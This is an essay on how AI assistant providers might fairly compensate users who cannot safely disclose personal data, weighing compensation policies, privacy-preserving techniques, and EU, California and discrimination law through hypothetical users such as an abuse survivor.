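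Some accident insurance pays a fixed sum for a broken leg, whether the customer is a dancer or an accountant, without measuring each person's loss. A provider could likewise use paired tests to set one amount of compensation for a missing address and another for a missing medical history. Because these tests can underestimate what people lose by withholding data, the provider should round up for anything that affects safety.

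The AI could also offer help that takes into account how much each group stands to lose. If it gives both the common and the uncommon answer and explains who needs which, the 100 get what they need, the 900 lose only a few seconds of reading, and the AI doesn't have to find out who belongs to which group.

### Who owes the compensation

Ana's former partner is to blame for most of the danger, and it would be just to make him pay. But a claim against him could help him find her, and he may have no money. A hospital treats a stabbing victim before the police catch the attacker. Similarly, someone else can owe Ana decent service, even if her former partner ought to repay them later.

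The duty to compensate people who withhold data probably doesn't fall on the AI alone. Korinek and Balwit, in a paper prepared for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, want societies both to enforce existing norms on developers and operators and to design new norms that apply directly to AI systems. An AI could follow a rule to work harder for people with blank profiles. But the provider decides how much computing power the AI may use and whether it can consult an expert, so even an AI that weighs everyone's interests equally can only distribute the resources the provider allows it.

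The case for putting the duty on the provider is better. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that companies offering long-term assistants have fiduciary duties to their users, like those of a trustee. The company controls things that matter to users' welfare, and users can't adequately protect themselves against its decisions. It also invites users to rely on it by designing an assistant that seems to act for them. Lange thinks this invitation can bind the company even if its contract says otherwise. The duties fall on whoever has the relevant control, and companies that share control share the duties. A company that sets the training goals owes loyalty in how it sets them, and one that controls monitoring and revisions owes care and good faith.

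Lange also points out that choosing what to disclose doesn't protect users from harm caused by a developer's own decisions. This applies to the block on uploads and the inferences from silence, which the provider introduced and can remove. With or without an insurance scheme, the provider should remove them at its own expense unless it can justify them.

Lange's argument is less helpful with the other 12 points. A provider owes fiduciary duties to each user separately, and Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work, so his account doesn't settle how much sharers should give up for Ana. His account also makes the duties more demanding when a system invites deeper disclosure. Since the duties depend partly on that invitation, Ana's blank profile need not reduce what the provider owes her, though she has invested less in the relationship than a user who has told the system everything.

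Making each provider compensate its own users would also spread the burden badly. Suppose a charity runs an assistant for survivors of abuse, and 60% of its users can't disclose safely. Full cover would take 7.2 points from each user if restoring one point uses up one, and 21.6 if it uses up three, while a company that recommends wine would give up almost nothing. The buyers in Dworkin's imagined market insure themselves as members of a society, not as customers of one company. His argument therefore supports covering the remaining loss through taxes, or at least through a fund to which all providers contribute.

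A government is poorly placed to compensate people who are hiding from it. If it uses health records to find migrants, it owes them more than anyone else does but is the least likely to pay. Providers would then have to offer what compensation they can afford.

Whoever makes disclosure more dangerous than it needs to be should also compensate people for the added harm, and can often save money by making disclosure safer. Suppose the provider gave Cara a way to keep her employer from getting her chats, and this cut her expected harm from 15 points to 5. Disclosing would then be worth 85 points to her, more than the 78 she gets by withholding, and only the 5 points of unavoidable harm would be left to compensate.

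## Compensating people without asking why they withhold

To compensate Ana but not Ben, a provider has to know why each of them left the profile blank. Ana left hers blank because a violent man is looking for her, and a record of that could be as dangerous as a record of her address. If she ticks a box marked "I can't disclose this safely", anyone who gets into her account learns that she is hiding. A migrant who says she fears the immigration authorities reveals her status to the provider. Cara would have to say that she is keeping something from her employer, who may be able to read the form.

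Ben could easily tick the same box. The provider couldn't tell his tick from Ana's without asking for evidence that would reveal even more about her.

### Having to prove a disadvantage

The philosopher Jonathan Wolff raised a similar problem about unemployment benefits in *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos* (1998). *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?* (Firth, 2013) quotes his example of someone who can't find work when jobs are plentiful. If benefits go only to people with fewer opportunities than others, this person has to convince officials that he lacks the talent for any available job. Wolff asks readers to think "how demeaning it must be" to admit this to oneself and then persuade others of it.

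He believes people would find such revelations shameful even in a society where everyone accepted egalitarian principles, which is a reason to prefer unconditional benefits. He also points out that people who constantly have to justify their claims may feel distrusted, and that claimants often face rudeness in real benefit systems.

Firth replies that people feel ashamed because they believe they lack some quality they need in order to have value. In a society of convinced egalitarians, nobody would think a person's value depended on marketable talents, so nobody would be ashamed of lacking them. By the same reasoning, Ana would feel no shame in a society where nobody thought less of people who had suffered abuse. But Firth defends luck egalitarianism only in the ideal case, and she sets aside the privacy of the people whose details the state collects. Privacy is Ana's main problem because,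 even without shame, she could be in danger if the wrong person read her answer.

Some luck egalitarians accept that fairness and respect can conflict, and say that fairness must sometimes give way. Firth thinks this concedes Wolff's main point. A provider can accept the concession, since it needs a workable policy more than a theory in which the two values never conflict. In 2010 Wolff explored gentler tests, such as sensitive interviews combined with counselling. These might spare Ana some humiliation, but the interviewer would still learn her secret.

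Elizabeth Anderson objected that applying luck egalitarianism would require officials to make intrusive and disrespectful judgements about people. Her example is a man with lung cancer who started smoking as a soldier. To decide whether the public should pay for his treatment, officials would have to judge whether he should have resisted smoking more firmly, given the pressure from his comrades, the stress of combat and his later chances to give up. She also thinks such judgements encourage people to present themselves as helpless.

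The tests for whether Ana chose to withhold could lead to the same kind of inquiry. A provider might ask whether she could have covered the address on her ID, or bought a second phone without her partner noticing. It needs to consider such questions when it designs options for thousands of users, but it would be cruel to make one frightened woman answer them before agreeing to help her.

### Asking, vouching and paying everyone

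The simplest policy is to ask for a reason and help anyone who gives a good one. This works for people who can safely state their reason, such as a man who lost his passport in a flood. For people who can't, the provider can reduce the danger by not asking for details, but then it can't detect false claims. A long form or a week's wait might discourage Ben, but it would also burden Ana.

Another policy relies on an intermediary that already knows the person's situation, such as a shelter or a clinic. The shelter gives Ana a code, she enters it, and the provider learns that somebody it trusts has vouched for her. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets the shelter sign the code without seeing it, so the shelter and the provider can't later match the code to Ana by comparing records. If clinics, libraries and trade unions all sign with the same key as the shelter, the code also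 doesn't reveal that she went to a shelter.

Intermediaries can help only the people who approach them. Lippy and colleagues found that reporting rules keep many abuse survivors from seeking help, which means that many of the people with the most to fear would have no code. Cara's doctor knows that she is ill but may not know whether her employer can read her chats.

The provider could also compensate every withholder. Nobody would have to explain anything, and Ben would get the same help as Ana.

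### Predicting who is worried about privacy

A fourth policy is to infer people's reasons from their behaviour. Attitudes to privacy, at least, are partly predictable. *Privacy Discrimination* (Hillebrand, Hermes and Böhm, 2022) predicted how concerned 385 students were about privacy from their age, gender and stated willingness to give a messaging company six kinds of information, such as their address and phone number. Its model placed about half of the students at exactly the right point on a five-point scale, and about 90% within one point of it. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because people who say they won't share information are usually worried about sharing it.

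*PrivacyReasoner* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict which of 14 privacy concerns a user of the technology forum Hacker News would raise about a given post. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.473 with the user's past comments and 0.335 without them. *User Behavior Analysis in Privacy Protection with Large Language Models* (Yang, 2025) reports that language models improve predictions of privacy preferences even when data is limited, though some of the study's data came from simulations.

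None of these researchers tried to predict whether a person was in danger. Ben might score 5 out of 5 for privacy concern because he hates profiling, while Ana might have scored 2 until the day she left her partner. To tell them apart, a system would have to gather more revealing evidence, such as answers to questions about restraining orders, from people who had already refused to give it their data.

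Using such a prediction to compensate Ana would cause the harm she was trying to avoid. She left the box blank so that nobody would have a record of her situation, but the provider would create one without her involvement, and it would be open to the same court orders and leaks. If the prediction were wrong, she would get no help and might never know why.

A company could also use the prediction against people. Hillebrand and colleagues describe how it could hide privacy settings from users it expects not to care, give them weaker defaults or ask them for more data. They knew of no public case, and thought legal hurdles or fear of public anger explained the absence better than technical difficulty did.

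Many users may not much mind what a model infers about them. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their chat histories. The participants reacted with more curiosity than distress. They were generally comfortable with the provider making and using such inferences, but less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps having them. Most found at least one inference uncomfortable, because it misrepresented them or because they didn't want the system to know or show it.

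But these people were willing to give researchers their chat histories, so their curiosity is weak evidence of how Ana would react to seeing "probably hiding from a former partner" on her screen.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose 1,000 people withhold data, 200 of them are forced to, and 60% of those 200 won't say why. If the provider asks for reasons and everyone who answers is honest, it fails to compensate 120 of the people who were forced. If it compensates everyone without asking, it reaches all 200 but also compensates the 800 who chose to withhold.

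The better policy depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose failing to compensate one person who was forced to withhold data is r times as bad as compensating one person who chose to. Asking people why they withhold then has a total error of 120r, and compensating everyone has a total error of 800, so compensating everyone is better when r is above about 6.7.

More generally, if p is the share of withholders who are forced and s is the share of those who won't say why, compensating everyone beats asking when:

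r > (1 − p) / (p × s)

The threshold depends heavily on these shares. If only 2% of withholders are forced, it rises to about 82. For an assistant used mainly by abuse survivors, where 60% of withholders might be forced, it falls to 1.1. If only a third of the 200 in the main example stayed silent, the threshold would be 12.

To compare all four policies, suppose also that intermediaries reach half of the forced withholders and wrongly vouch for 2% of the others. Suppose that a prediction system finds 70% of the forced withholders and wrongly selects 20% of the others, which probably overstates its accuracy.

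| Policy | Forced withholders missed | People paid who chose to withhold | Total error | Lowest error when r is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a reason | 120 | 0 | 120r | below 0.8 |
| Rely on intermediaries | 100 | 16 | 100r + 16 | 0.8 to 3.6 |
| Infer from behaviour | 60 | 160 | 60r + 160 | 3.6 to 10.7 |
| Compensate everyone | 0 | 800 | 800 | above 10.7 |

Asking people why they withhold does well only on the assumption that nobody lies. If 2% or more of the people who chose to withhold falsely claimed to be in danger, intermediaries would do better than asking at any value of r.

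Inference looks good in the table because the calculation leaves out the harm of working out people's secrets. The system correctly identifies 140 people who didn't want anyone to know their situation. If being exposed is a fifth as bad for each of them as missing out on compensation, inference's total error rises to 88r + 160, and it is never the best policy. Intermediaries are then best for r between 0.8 and about 7.8, and above that the provider should compensate everyone.

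A provider can estimate r from what the help takes away from other users. Suppose each withholder could get back 12 points, and each point restored takes k points from other users. Failing to compensate Ana leaves her 12 points short, while compensating Ben takes 12k points from other users. If all points matter equally, r is 1/k, and k must be below 0.15 for compensating everyone to be better than asking. If the 12 points concern safety and matter five times as much as the points other users lose, the limit on k rises to 0.75. So the provider should compensate everyone when the help takes little from other users or the danger is serious, and be more selective when the help takes a lot from them and adds only a little convenience.

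### Help that gives people away

Even a provider that never asks for a reason can expose people through the help it gives them. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that write to other people on a user's behalf, for example to arrange a hotel for a conference. The assistant's memory contained records that pointed to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, pregnancy or money trouble. In one example, the assistant's reply never mentions diabetes but asks for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. To test for leaks, a second model read the reply and made three guesses at the sensitive fact. These tests used only tasks that the assistant could complete without acting on that fact.

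Huang and colleagues generated five replies in each case and counted a leak if any of them led to a correct guess. They then subtracted the rate of correct guesses when the memory contained no sensitive records. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced the leaks but hardly affected how often the replies met all the user's necessary requirements:

| Model | Leaks, ordinary instructions | Leaks, privacy instructions | Requirements met, ordinary instructions | Requirements met, privacy instructions |
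|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 40.8% | 25.2% | 95.1% | 94.8% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 26.1% | 16.2% | 90.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 19.4% | 16.3% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 55.7% | 27.4% | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 61.3% | 37.4% | 97.1% | 94.8% |

With the privacy instructions, the first three models stated the sensitive fact in under 1% of cases, so a provider that checked only for forbidden words would have missed most of the leaks. A more discreet assistant could ask whether the room has a fridge without saying what the fridge is for.

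Compensation can give people away in the same way. Suppose only people who say they are in danger get extra help, and Ana's former partner sees that help on her phone. If nobody lies, he can be sure that she is hiding. If the help comes through intermediaries, 100 of the 116 people who get it are forced withholders, so he can be 86% sure. If every withholder gets it, only one in five recipients is forced, and he learns no more from the help than he did from her blank profile. The error sums don't include this advantage of compensating every withholder.

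### Better answers without the missing facts

Some kinds of help cost hardly any more when Ben gets them too. A better generic model costs the same to develop whether 200 or 1,000 withholders use it. Joren and colleagues' participatory systems are one way to build on such a model. The developer trains a pool of models that need different amounts of personal data. Each user gets the one that works best for people who reported the same facts, and the system doesn't ask for a fact that wouldn't improve the prediction. A woman who reports her age but not her HIV status can therefore still benefit from reporting her age. The full search for the best set of questions is practical for up to about eight attributes.

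People who report nothing may still get only the generic model's accuracy. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with the same question, that leaves 100 with useless advice. Protected User Consent has a similar limit, since it stops a model from penalising people who withhold a fact but doesn't supply the fact.

The assistant can help the 100 by giving a separate answer for each circumstance that would change its advice, such as one painkiller for most people and a different one for anyone who is pregnant. Everyone gets the same text, so nobody looking at the screen can tell which answer applies to the user. But four yes-or-no facts have 16 combinations, and few people will read 16 answers. The assistant should give separate answers only where the advice really differs, and put the dangerous cases first.

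The success of Litvak and Liu's checklist suggests that branches could prevent a good deal of harm. They can warn Cara about a medicine, for example. But they are worse at replacing a missing detail, and they can't supply the address a courier needs to reach Ana.

A provider can also use more computation on withholders' requests. A model might draft answers for five kinds of user and check each draft for danger, which takes roughly ten times as much computing as writing one answer. The extra computation may catch a risk that a quick answer would overlook, but no amount of it will reveal Ana's address.

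Human help can go further, but it is expensive. If experts charge $30 a month to check one person's answers, covering all 1,000 withholders costs $30,000 a month, while covering only the 116 who come through intermediaries costs $3,480. A provider could therefore give branched answers to everyone and reserve the experts for people with a code. Ana can also tell a lawyer facts that she won't type, as long as neither of them enters those facts into the assistant, as Heppner did. Some professionals have to report abuse, so Ana should know an expert's obligations before she says anything.

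### Safer ways to share

A provider can also compensate people by making disclosure less dangerous, for example by processing sensitive facts on the user's own device. If Ana is looking for a restaurant, the provider's server could send a list for the whole city and her phone could pick out the ones near her home, so the provider never gets her address. But this has the drawbacks of any local model, including weaker answers and no protection from someone who can unlock her phone.

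An assistant that books or buys things also has to contact other services. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) reports that records of these requests can reveal facts such as a user's religion or health. Highly specific identifiers were much harder to infer, with 35 of 16,000 predictions correct. Keeping the model on the phone might therefore hide Cara's identity but still reveal that someone with her illness is using the service.

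Short retention means the provider deletes the data soon after using it. This helps only with dangers from stored records. Suppose 20 of the 50 points of harm that Ana expects from disclosure come from the provider's records, and the other 30 come from her former partner seeing her phone. Even perfect deletion would leave the 30, so disclosing would be worth 60 points to her, less than the 66 she gets by withholding. She also can't check that the provider has deleted anything, and a judge can suspend deletion, as happened in the 2025 order against OpenAI.

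A proof of a single attribute lets a person reveal one fact and nothing else. For example, a government or bank signs a digital record of her details, and she uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the record puts her age over 18 without revealing her name or date of birth. This is a good way to lift an age limit, but it restores little of the information loss, because knowing that Ana is an adult doesn't help an assistant find her a restaurant.

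People without official papers may have no record to base a proof on. Easy proofs can also set off the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described. Once most adults can easily prove their age, a provider may start to treat everyone who doesn't as a child. Several proofs that are harmless on their own can together identify a person, just as the details in an anonymous chat can.

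## What the law allows a provider to do to people who withhold

European and Californian law limit how a provider may treat people who withhold data, though no law requires a provider to build on-device processing just because that would be fair to Ana. Some of these limits correspond quite closely to the causes of the service gap. The European rules mostly concern whether people can refuse consent freely. California's main rule prohibits companies from punishing people who use their privacy rights.

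### Refusing consent under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers companies of any size that offer services, including AI assistants, to people in the EU. A company needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent, to use personal data. If it relies on consent, Article 7 requires it to be able to prove that the person consented. Under Article 7(4), anyone judging whether consent was freely given must take "utmost account" of whether the service "is conditional on consent to the processing of personal data that is not necessary" for the contract.

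The regulation's recitals, explanatory notes used to interpret its articles, go further. Under Recital 42, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, consent is not free if a person is "unable to refuse or withdraw consent without detriment". Under Recital 43, consent is presumed not to be free when a provider requires it for a service that does not need it.

European regulators have given two examples to show when worse service counts as a detriment. In the first, a lifestyle app asks to use the phone's motion sensor, which it doesn't need. The app stops working properly when a user withdraws her consent, and the regulators count that as a detriment. In the second, a fashion retailer tailors discounts to customers who agree to share their shopping preferences. A customer who withdraws his consent goes back to the ordinary discounts. The regulators don't consider this a detriment, because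 he has lost only a permissible incentive.

Suppose the assistant's provider relies on consent to store profiles. Ana and Ben each lose 24 points. The 12 from missing data resemble the tailored discounts. The 4 from the block on file uploads resemble the broken app, since the assistant can read a file without knowing anyone's address. The 8 from short answers probably do too, because the provider could have given Ana and Ben fuller answers. If so, the GDPR protects both of them from the half of the loss caused by the upload block and short answers, but not from the half caused by missing data.

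The 12 points may not all be lawful. Guidance on consent lists "significant negative consequences" as a form of detriment. Bland travel tips hardly qualify, but medical advice that becomes dangerous without a medical history might.

The GDPR also restricts some inferences from silence, even where nobody has refused consent. Health data belongs to a special category that companies may use only under narrow exceptions, such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice has held that this category includes data that reveals someone's health indirectly, whether or not the information is correct. If the assistant infers from Cara's blank medical history that she is ill, it is handling health data, even if the inference is wrong. An inference that she is a casual user doesn't get this extra protection.

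The rule about detriment applies only if the provider relies on consent. A provider may instead claim that it needs the data to perform its contract with the user. That claim is plausible for a delivery address. Someone who withholds her address doesn't get the delivery, and the rules about free consent don't protect her.

The European Commission has proposed to widen another ground, "legitimate interest", in a reform package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, companies could then use personal data to train or operate AI under certain conditions. They would need to ask for consent less often, so the protection for people who refuse it would matter less often. Governments resisted, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a compromise text of May 21, 2026 deleted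 this change and two of the Commission's three other main GDPR reforms. The law firm Noerr describes a further text of June 10 but reports no decisive progress in the talks. A related but separate package on the EU's AI Act moved faster.

### Paying for privacy

A provider might charge people who refuse to let it use their data. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did this in November 2023. Its users in the EU could either agree to the use of their data for personalised ads or pay a monthly subscription for a version without ads. This is known as "consent or pay".

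Meta could point to the Court of Justice's July 2023 judgment in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*. The case arose after Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, forbade the company in 2019 to combine users' data from different sources without their consent. The court ruled that users must be free to refuse unnecessary uses of their data without having to give up the social network altogether, so Meta had to offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Barczentewicz's critique, *A First Take on the European Commission's DMA Decision Against Meta*, relies on those words to argue that the law does not require the alternative to be free.

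The judges also thought that personalised content was useful to Facebook's users but apparently not necessary, though they left the final decision to the German court. That reasoning only partly applies to an assistant. A social network can show posts in date order without knowing anything about the user, but a search for a restaurant within walking distance needs a location.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, took a stricter view of fees. In Opinion 08/2024, it advised large platforms that charge for the alternative to consider also offering a free version without behavioural advertising (ads based on tracking what people do) (EDPB, 2024). Whether such a version exists has a "substantial impact" on whether consent is valid. Any fee must also be low enough to leave people a free choice.

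The provider of an assistant that carries ads could copy Meta's model by charging, say, €8 a month to people who refuse to let it use their chats for advertising. Ben can decide whether his privacy is worth €8. A woman whose violent partner reads her bank statements may have the money but be unable to spend it, because he would see the payment. A regulator that asked only whether people could afford the fee would overlook this problem.

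### Service that is no worse than it has to be

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) contains the rule that best fits the causes of the service gap, but it binds only very large companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". Article 5(2) requires a gatekeeper to get a person's consent before combining their data from one of its main services with data from its other services or from third parties. If the person refuses, the gatekeeper may not ask again for the same purpose for a year.

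Under Recital 37 of the Digital Markets Act, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Recital DMA 37*, people who refuse consent must get a less personalised version that is not "of degraded quality", unless the degradation is "a direct consequence of the gatekeeper not being able to process such personal data". This exception nearly matches the definition of information loss.

Under draft guidelines by the European Commission and EDPB (2025), the two versions of the service should be the same in performance, experience and conditions of access, with "no suppressed functionalities". If missing data will lower quality, the gatekeeper should tell users when it asks for consent. By this standard, a gatekeeper could defend the 12 points Ben loses to missing information, but not the upload block. It would also struggle to defend the short answers, because they come from the assistant's assumptions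 about people who refuse.

Even some of the 12 points may be open to challenge. If a gatekeeper leaves out a safeguard that needs no personal data, such as Litvak and Liu's checklist, the extra harm arguably results from the gatekeeper's own design and is not a direct consequence of lacking the data.

The Commission first applied Article 5(2) to Meta in April 2025. It found that Meta's "consent or pay" model gave users neither an equivalent version that used less of their data nor a way to consent freely, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*. It also found that if the version for people who consent is free, the alternative should in principle be free. The Commission fined Meta €200 million, according to its *Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025). The decision covered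 March to November 2024.

Meta had by then added a free option with "less personalised ads". But the published decision left open whether Meta was still breaking the law, according to Barczentewicz's *How will the EU DMA "pay or consent" decision impact Meta's business?* In July 2025 the Commission warned Meta that its model needed more work, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Faces New EU Tech Antitrust Clash After €200 Million Fine* (2025). Meta complained in *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* (2025) that "the goalposts kept shifting" during the talks. It also asked a court to annul the decision, and Gupta's *Meta's €200M DMA fine over 'pay or consent'* lists the case as pending.

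Meta then agreed to change the choice again, starting in January 2026. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) describes the new version as an effective choice between sharing all data for fully personalised ads and sharing less data for ads with more limited personalisation. The Commission planned to collect evidence afterwards on how many people chose each option.

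The consumer organisation BEUC objects in *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026) that people still have to choose between paying and seeing ads before they learn that the less personalised version exists. Those who pick that version also get "ad breaks", which interrupt their browsing. BEUC argues that the breaks can't be a direct consequence of missing data, because a lack of data doesn't require a provider to add pauses.

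BEUC campaigns for consumers, but its argument follows the wording of Recital 37 closely. Even if less personalised ads earn less and Meta has to show them more forcefully to make the same money, the ad breaks result from lost revenue and are at most an indirect consequence of the missing data. If lost revenue were enough, a gatekeeper could justify almost any penalty by showing that people who withhold data are less profitable.

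The draft guidelines would settle some of this. The European Commission (2026) expected to adopt the final version in the last quarter of the year. *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation*, a European Law Blog post written after mid-July, still describes the guidelines as a draft.

### Gatekeepers and chatbots

Few of Ana's dealings with an assistant would fall under Article 5(2). The Act can cover "virtual assistants", which it defines as software that handles requests and, based on them, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. A chatbot that reads email and books tables could fit that definition. But the full duties apply only once the Commission has designated the company and listed the service. The law presumes that a company qualifies if, among other things, it has either a market value of at least €75 billion or a yearly EU turnover of at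 least €7.5 billion for three years, and also has a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A small company's assistant will not meet those figures.

Even for a designated assistant, the rule might not apply in the most common case. According to the draft guidelines, Article 5(2) doesn't cover data that a service gets directly from its own interactions with a user, as long as it uses nothing from other services or third parties. The address that Ana declines to type in is that kind of data. The rule would protect Ben if Meta wanted a separately provided chatbot to learn from what he does on Facebook. He could refuse, and his refusal alone wouldn't justify giving him a worse chatbot.

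The Act draws the line there because its main purpose is to stop the largest companies from using the data they hold to shut out competitors, and protecting people like Ana is partly a side effect.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, governs recommender systems, which decide what people see on social networks and similar platforms. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in final form on September 17, advise platforms that offer a version without profiling to present both versions equally. While someone uses the version without profiling, the platform should also stop collecting data to profile her. If assistants followed the same rule, Ben could turn off personalisation and know that the provider was not still building a profile of him. But the rule covers online platforms, and a chatbot that only answers its own user's questions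 is not obviously one.

### California's price for data

California generally lets companies collect data without asking for consent, but it gives people rights over data that a business has or is collecting, including rights to see it, delete it and stop its sale. Section 1798.125 of the state's Civil Code forbids a business to discriminate against people for using these rights. The business may not refuse them service, charge them more or give them "a different level or quality" of service.

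Under a large exception, a business may treat people differently for withholding data if the difference is "reasonably related to the value provided to the business by the consumer's data". It may also pay people for their data, as long as they opt in and the terms are not "unjust, unreasonable, coercive, or usurious".

State regulations let a business calculate the value of a person's data in several ways, including by using the marginal value of one person's data, the average value, or the revenue or profit that the data produces. The business must choose a reasonable method in good faith and document it. A business that can't estimate the value, or can't show that the difference in service is reasonably related to it, may not impose the difference.

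Suppose an assistant with 10 million users makes an extra $40 million a year in profit from their profiles. The average profile is then worth $4 a year to the provider. The marginal value may be much lower, perhaps 50 cents, because the provider learns little from one more person. If Ben deletes his profile and the provider responds by blocking his file uploads, a feature other companies sell for $5 a month, he loses $60 a year. It would be hard to call that loss reasonably related to the $4 the provider is making up for.

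But if the provider sold advertising and made $80 a year from each profile, the same block might be lawful, even though Ben would lose the same feature for the same reason. California's exception is based on what the business loses, which matches Dworkin's price only if the business would otherwise pass that loss on to other users.

The original 2018 statute referred to the value provided "to the consumer" by the consumer's data. Legislators treated this as a drafting mistake and changed it to "the business" in 2019. Read literally, the original wording would have set a rule much closer to Recital 37. A provider could have given Ben worse service only to the extent that his own data would have improved it for him, which is his information loss.

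The regulations do consider whether the business needs the data. In one of their examples, a bookseller shows coupons in pop-up windows on its website, but stops showing them to a customer after she has her data deleted, including her email address. That is discrimination unless the coupons' value is reasonably related to the value of her data, since the bookseller doesn't need an email address to show her a pop-up window. The upload block is similar.

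Unlike the bookseller's customer, Ana may not be protected, because the statute covers people who have used one of its rights, and leaving a box blank is not clearly a use of one. If she had typed in her address and then had it deleted, she could argue that the upload block punished her for the deletion. Her argument is much weaker if she never typed it in, so the law protects her better after she has taken the risk of disclosure that she was trying to avoid.

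The statute covers for-profit businesses with yearly revenue above about $26.6 million and some smaller ones that trade heavily in data. This includes the leading AI companies but not a charity that runs an assistant for abuse survivors.

Applied to the 24 points that Ana and Ben each lose, the three main rules give roughly these results:

| | Missing data (12 points) | Inference from silence (8) | Upload block (4) | Which assistants it reaches |
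|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Usually allowed | Probably a detriment | Probably a detriment | Any offered in the EU, where the provider relies on consent |
| Digital Markets Act | Allowed if the loss follows directly from lacking the data | Hard to excuse | Not excused | Gatekeepers' assistants, for data from other sources |
| California | Probably allowed, as no punishment is involved | Allowed if reasonably related to the data's value to the business | Allowed on the same condition | Those of larger businesses, after a user has used a privacy right |

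### Ana and Ben in the eyes of the law

None of these rules gives Ana more than Ben. The GDPR comes closest to the idea of a forced choice, but it addresses pressure to *share*, by making consent invalid if people had no real way to refuse. This does little for Ana, who would gladly have consented but cannot do so safely because a violent man is looking for her.

One GDPR right depends on a person's circumstances. Article 21 lets people object to some uses of their data "on grounds relating to" their particular situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons. Ana could use this to make a company stop handling her address, but she would have to explain her situation, and the article doesn't entitle her to better service.

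Discrimination law might fill the gap. Under EU law, a rule that looks neutral is indirect discrimination if it puts one group at a "particular disadvantage", unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. EU directives prohibit this in consumer services on grounds of sex and ethnic origin. More women than men have to hide from a violent partner, so a woman could argue that penalising people who leave their profiles blank indirectly discriminates by sex.

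People like Ben make that harder to prove. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 female and 1,000 male users. Forty of the women and 10 of the men can't safely give their address, and another 200 women and 200 men prefer not to. The upload block affects 240 women and 210 men, a difference that a court might dismiss as small. If the court counted only the people who can't safely give their address, it would find four women affected for every man.

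Courts applying an older British test had to answer almost exactly that question. They compared the proportions of each group who could comply with a requirement. In *Mandla v Dowell Lee* (1983), a school would not let a Sikh boy wear a turban, and the House of Lords held that "can comply" meant "can in practice". The boy could physically take off his turban, just as Ana can physically type in her address. Under that test she would count as unable to comply and Ben would not. She might still have lost, because 96% of the women and 99% of the men could comply, and the law required a considerable difference. Britain has since replaced the test with one closer to the EU's.

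A man in Ana's position may also be able to complain. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company had put its meters in a mostly Roma district six metres or more above the ground, too high to read easily. The Court of Justice held that a shopkeeper there who was not Roma could complain too, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours.

Even if Ana proves a disadvantage, the provider can try to justify it. The information loss would be easy to justify, because the provider can't use an address it doesn't have. The upload block would be harder to justify if its aim was to collect more profiles, and easier if it prevented serious misuse.

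Other people at risk fit the protected groups less well. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that employers who exploited two migrant domestic workers because of their insecure immigration status had not racially discriminated against them. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act lists immigration status, but outside disability cases it requires intentional discrimination. A rule that treats all blank profiles alike would therefore usually not violate it.

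Cara may do better, at least in Britain. If her illness counts as a disability, the Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to anticipate disabled customers' needs and make reasonable adjustments. A provider could meet that duty by writing medical warnings that work without a medical history, so Cara wouldn't have to disclose anything about herself.

The same Act protects philosophical beliefs, so discrimination law may cover Ben too. A British tribunal accepted in 2009 that a serious conviction about climate change could qualify. Ben might have a claim on similar grounds if he is convinced that free people shouldn't let companies keep files on them, but not if he merely finds profiling creepy.

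If Ana brought any of these claims herself, she would probably have to tell a court why she withholds her address, and her former partner might read the judgment. Consumer organisations can spare people this disclosure by complaining themselves. In 2024, BEUC coordinated its member groups' complaints to privacy regulators about Meta's model. A similar complaint about an upload block could rely on the provider's own help pages, without naming anyone who is hiding.
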